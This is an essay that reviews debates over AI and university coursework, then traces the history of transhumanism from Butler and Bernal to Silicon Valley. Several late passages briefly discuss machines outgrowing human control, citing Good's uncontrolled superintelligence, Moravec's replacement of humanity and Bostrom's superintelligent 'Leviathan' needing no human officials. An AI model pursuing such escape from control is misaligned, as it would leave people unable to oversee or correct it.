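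A small example of this followed Sagar's own article. Leiter Reports' blog post *AI will destroy universities* (2026) quoted him at length, and a commenter called André Hampshire argued below it that AI threatens only the unsupervised essay and that writing was never a reliable sign of thinking. Somebody asked whether AI had written the comment, and Hampshire complained that people were judging his style and ignoring his argument. That complaint is fair in a debate, because an argument is good or bad whoever makes it, but it doesn't work for coursework, where the teacher already knows the arguments and is trying to find out whether the student does.

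### Writing as practice

An essay is also an exercise, and Sagar thinks shortcuts may be a more insidious problem than outright cheating. He says "Writing is thinking", because students don't know whether they understand an idea until they have tried to write it down. *The text is not the product*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, similarly argues that a humanities course exists to produce people who understand things, and that the essays themselves aren't needed. On this view, a student who hands in a flawless essay by a chatbot misses the practice the assignment was meant to provide.

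Research on learning gives Sagar some support. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found that AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but that results were mixed when they were tested without it. Tutoring programs that explained the steps looked more promising than general chatbots that gave the answer. The review drew on 20 studies that could show cause and effect, and the November update of the same title (AI Hub for Education, 2026) covered 52. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), published in *Education Week*, reported that some uses of AI looked more promising than others, but that almost all came with caveats.

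These reviews were written for schools, and many of the experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about a three-year philosophy degree. They are still much better than most of the available evidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that each pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached favourable conclusions, but the auditors found serious flaws in them.

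### Exams, vivas and permitted use

Sagar wants at least a partial return to pen and paper, which would establish who wrote the answer and give students a reason to learn the material beforehand. Brian Leiter, the law professor who runs Leiter Reports, has given up the take-home essays he set for thirty years and now holds a four-hour exam in class without internet access. The usual objection is that exams test the wrong things. Cathy Elliott, a vice-dean at University College London, told Taylor, in *AI versus the universities*, that they measure memory and writing speed. This is a good objection to a closed-book exam of three questions in three hours, but a weaker one to a long open-book exam. Even a long exam, however, leaves no time for research or for a second draft, which is where much of the thinking in an essay happens.

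The other obstacle is space. The university's "AI Lead" told Sagar's department that returning to mostly exam-based assessment was not an option, and Sagar thinks this is partly because King's has more students than it could fit into exam rooms. The staff were told to be so inspiring that students wouldn't want to misuse AI. A law lecturer at another British university told Leiter Reports that an exam for 100 students needs about ten rooms, because many students are entitled to extra time or a room of their own. Software to lock laptops during an exam costs £15,000 to £30,000 a year for a whole university, roughly the fees of two or three British undergraduates. The lecturer suggested temporary buildings and an exam period of five weeks instead of three. A university that can put up a tent for graduation could do all of this, so the shortage of space looks more like a management failure than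 an unavoidable limit.

A viva is the most direct remedy, and the one Turing would have recognised. Students who pasted in a paragraph usually can't explain why it is there, unlike those who wrote their own. However, twenty minutes each for 300 students comes to 100 hours, even with only one examiner, and nervous students may do badly on work that is their own. A department could instead question a random sample of students and announce in advance that anyone might be called. This would take far less time, while keeping the long essay and making cheating riskier.

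Universities can also allow AI in some assessments and exclude it from others, as Stephenson and Armstrong recommend. Expecting students to use AI makes sense where graduates will use it at work, and it removes the need to police its use. But it makes the text even weaker evidence of what the student can do alone. Stephenson and Armstrong also describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Students who had help from AI and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had only the AI did worst and were the most confident. Dan Sarofian-Butin argued in Times Higher Education that pen-on-paper essays were a desperate and retrograde step. He also reported there that he had encouraged his students to use ChatGPT for the hard parts and that they had let it do all their thinking.

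Supervised exams are therefore the best basis for a grade, with vivas where a department can afford them, and essays are worth keeping mainly as practice. This deals with cheating, but Sagar also has financial reasons for calling the threat existential. Universities depend on fees, home students' fees have fallen by about 30% in real terms, and students borrow about £50,000 in the hope of a better job. If employers replace graduate trainees with AI, he argues, fewer people will pay for a degree. That could happen even if no student cheated. In the meantime, universities that avoid exams to keep their students happy risk making their degrees less valuable, since employers have little reason to pay extra for a graduate whose degree may have been earned by a chatbot.

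## The history of transhumanism

People feared that machines would make them redundant long before ChatGPT, though some have welcomed the prospect. In October 2026, a month before the Sagar episode, Runciman began his series on transhumanism. His guest, Duncan Bell, is a Cambridge professor who has been working on a book on the subject.

Runciman released "Origins" on 7 October and "New Horizons" on 11 October, and announced a later part on Silicon Valley. In the Past Present Future description of "New Horizons", he asked whether supercomputers promised new human possibilities or human obsolescence, why transhumanism moved from the left to the right, what changed when space travel became real, and who thought it was a good idea to freeze their own heads. The description names no thinkers, but Bell and the political theorist Apolline Taillandier had already covered the period in *Cosmos-Politanism*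 (2024), which traces the movement from two British socialists in the 1920s to the philosophers whose work tech money supports today. Bell also contributed to a short book with the literary scholar Douglas Mao. According to Progressive Geographies' *Duncan Bell and Douglas Mao, Utopia* (2026), Bell shows in his part how the threat of technological annihilation and the hope of overcoming human limits have shaped a century of utopian and dystopian writing.

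### Butler's warning

Runciman had dealt with the fear of obsolescence before, in *Butler on Machines*, a solo talk for Talking Politics' earlier *History of Ideas* series. The talk is about Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator reaches a country where people keep broken machines in a museum and his watch alarms the authorities. Centuries earlier, a scholar had convinced the Erewhonians that machines would evolve past humans, and they destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Runciman also discusses Butler in his book *The History of Ideas* (2024).

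The scholar applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines, arguing that their present lack of consciousness proves little about future machines, because consciousness evolved on an Earth that once had none and machines improve much faster than animals do. The scholar also argued that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs bumblebees.

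A second Erewhonian writer answered that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, so a better spade makes a stronger person. Butler joked about who would get these new powers by having the writer rank people by horse-power, with the rich at the top because they could afford the most limbs. Butler had set out both answers to Runciman's question about supercomputers roughly ninety years before they existed.

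The first scholar's comparison with evolution is weak because people choose which machines to build, whereas clover does not choose its bees. But a company or country that gives up a useful machine may lose to one that keeps it, so people are less free to choose than they seem. Runciman's reading list for the talk included *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) by George Dyson, who also read Hobbes's *Leviathan* as a forerunner of AI.

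### Origins

Writers on transhumanism disagree about when it began. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) goes back to prehistoric burials. Critical Posthumanism points to Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man*, published in the same year as *Erewhon*, which already included space colonies, immortality and a humanity that thinks as one mind. Bell and Taillandier prefer the years after the First World War, when natural selection and genetics made the old wish look like something scientists could fulfil. That seems the best choice for a history of political ideas, because it was then that people began to argue about who should run the programme.

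In *Daedalus* (1924), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that embryos would grow outside the womb, which he called ectogenesis, and that selective breeding might make it possible "to change character as quickly as institutions". Political thinkers had taken human nature as given and looked for institutions to suit it. Haldane thought biologists could work on changing human nature too.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). People would begin life in a factory, grown outside the womb, and spend 60 to 120 years in an unmodified "larval" state, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then give them new senses and limbs and replace their remaining organs with artificial parts. Finally, electrical links between brains would produce a compound being that could survive the death of any member. Bernal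 expected these changes to divide the species, and he suggested that the improved humans might move into space and leave Earth as a zoo, managed so well that the people in it would not know they were in one.

Both men were on the left, but their plans were not very democratic. Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. Haldane attacked Nazi race science and the class prejudice of most eugenicists, yet he still wanted to prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent". Somebody has to decide who belongs to that one per cent, and that is the kind of political decision that better biology was supposed to make unnecessary.

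Runciman wants to rewire corporations, whereas Bell and Taillandier found that transhumanists of all parties would rather start by changing human nature.

### New Horizons

Bernal had assumed that people would need new bodies to live in space. In 1960, a year before Yuri Gagarin's flight, the scientists Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" and similarly argued that it made more sense to adapt an astronaut's body to space than to take along a piece of Earth's environment. They proposed devices that would inject drugs automatically to keep the body working. The space agencies instead sent unmodified astronauts in pressurised cabins, as they still do, and these flights made space colonies seem more plausible but new bodies less necessary.

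It also gave transhumanists somewhere to imagine living without a government. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American novelist and futurist, looked forward to "orbital societies" free of bureaucracy. He renamed himself FM-2030, after the year in which he hoped to turn 100. He was equally optimistic about computers. He thought that networks would let everyone vote on everything, which would make governments unnecessary, and that tiny computers in the brain would store information and connect people's minds.

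The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, imagined in a 1965 paper a machine better than people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. If it were not, the new powers Esfandiary described would belong to the machines rather than to people.

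The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that machines would replace humans. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) quotes him writing "This is the end" in 1987 and hoping that people would take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec also described how humans could join the machines. A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program to imitate it. The patient switches back and forth between the tissue and the program and, if they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. The surgeon continues until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

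Whether uploading counts as survival depends on what a person is. Moravec thought a person is a pattern, which can move from one material to another as a piece of music can. But a surgeon could also copy the brain and leave it intact. The patient and the copy could then both claim the same life, and the patient would still grow old and die. Uploading is the greatest of the new human possibilities if Moravec was right, but if he was wrong, it kills the patient and leaves a machine with the patient's memories.

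### Frozen heads

Cryonics is for people who expect such technology but may not live to see it. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, made the case for it in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and in 1967 James Bedford, a retired psychologist, became the first person frozen in the hope of being revived. Today a team begins cooling the body as soon as a doctor has declared the customer dead. They then replace the blood with a solution that hardens like glass and limits damage from ice, and store the body in liquid nitrogen at −196°C.

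Some customers pay to preserve only the head, which costs less. If memory and character are in the brain, a civilisation able to repair the brain could presumably also supply a new body or upload the mind as Moravec described. FM-2030 died in 2000, thirty years before the year he hoped to reach, and the Alcor foundation in Arizona has kept him in storage since. Max More, a British philosopher who became a leading transhumanist in the late 1980s, ran Alcor for most of the 2010s.

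The argument for cryonics is that burial and cremation offer no chance of revival, so even a tiny chance is worth something to people who can afford it. But nobody has ever revived a person, or any large mammal, from the temperatures used in cryonics, and the process may destroy the fine structure that would need to survive. The customer also depends on an organisation staying solvent for perhaps centuries. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics society ran short of money and nine bodies thawed. Max More wanted to do without the state, but his customers need a durable corporation and courts that enforce contracts, so they depend on states and corporations, the artificial agents that Runciman wrote about in *The Handover*.

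### From left to right

More's politics are the best evidence that transhumanism moved to the right. In 1988, he and Tom W. Bell, then students in California, founded a magazine called *Extropy*, which combined transhumanism with libertarianism. More drew on the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Duncan Bell and Taillandier, he took economic success as a sign of moral superiority. Tom Bell planned a community in international waters, outside the reach of any state.

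Twenty years later these ideas had a rich patron in Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In a 2009 essay, he wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He named cyberspace, outer space and the sea as places to escape from politics, and rejected the idea that death is inevitable. He also gave money to a group planning floating cities. Thiel and Elon Musk both later supported Donald Trump. According to an interview about his book *The Nerd Reich* (Guerrero, 2026), the journalist Gil Durán traces a line from obscure philosophers to Thiel, Musk, Trump and JD Vance. Durán is hostile to his subjects, and his subtitle includes the words "Silicon Valley fascism", but Thiel's views are explicit in his own essay.

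The move had several likely reasons. Haldane and Bernal had looked to the Soviet Union as a model, but it came to make scientific government look bad. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a liberal who wrote a book against Soviet control of genetics. The movement's centre also shifted from Britain to the United States, along with scientific and economic power. The technology probably mattered too. Selective breeding only works on a whole population, so its supporters needed a government or a world body, whereas a company can sell implants and cryonics to individual customers.

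However, Bell and Taillandier describe a move from socialism to liberalism, a term they use for everything from social democracy to the abolition of the state. Many of the people they discuss do not belong on the right. Esfandiary thought capitalists and socialists equally doctrinaire, and a libertarian reviewer complained about his "outdated socialist economic views". Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones.

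The sociologist James Hughes is further to the left. In *World Transhumanism (2000-09-22)*, Hughes (2026) reissued an interview with Bostrom from his old radio show, which he had advertised as a vision of a "radically democratic future". His institute still promotes what he calls technoprogressive ideas and co-hosted a two-day event with London Futurists in September 2026.

Many conservatives also dislike transhumanism. Francis Fukuyama called it the world's most dangerous idea, and Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* counts him among the "bioconservatives", who think it dehumanising. In Futures Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, More explained his principle of morphological freedom, the right to modify oneself in any way one chooses. That includes changing sex, and Martine Rothblatt, a transgender entrepreneur, has argued for transhumanism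 on those grounds. This makes the principle hard to reconcile with the politics of Trump's coalition.

The description's question is therefore too simple. Transhumanism's richest backers did move to the right, but its thinkers spread out.

### Silicon Valley

Transhumanism has direct links to today's AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects the comparison of corporations with superintelligence, was active on the *Extropy* mailing list as a young man. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky, however, wanted to prevent such companies from building superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. Altman also paid $10,000 in 2018 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for uploading.

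Wright argues that many of Silicon Valley's most influential leaders have expected machines to replace humanity as we know it. They have quarrelled over whether to want this. According to Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for caring whether humans survived. Musk helped to found OpenAI, and then Neuralink, which makes brain implants that he hopes will let people keep up with AI. This is the second Erewhonian's answer, in which the machine becomes a limb. So far the implants let paralysed people control a computer by thought, which is wonderful for them but far from keeping up with AI.

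In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Henry Farrell (2025), who thinks of language models as social technologies, compared Yudkowsky's "glorious transhumanist future" with the promises of Renaissance alchemists, who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money on the Philosopher's Stone. The comparison is fair to the promises of immortality, for which there is still no evidence. It is less fair to AI, because the alchemists never made any gold, while AI companies have built machines that do much of what people once thought only humans could do. People also dreamed of flying for thousands of years before they did it, so the age of a wish doesn't prove that new ways of pursuing it will fail.

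Transhumanism's political hopes deserve more suspicion. Bostrom has imagined a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world that could settle conflicts and enforce treaties. It might take the form of what he called a "global superintelligent Leviathan". Hobbes's Leviathan depended on human officials and soldiers, who could refuse an order, but a superintelligent one might not need them. Bell and Taillandier observe that most transhumanists, whether socialist or liberal, ultimately hope for a world without politics. Someone would still have to choose the values that such a machine enforced, and if a company built it first, the company might make that choice.
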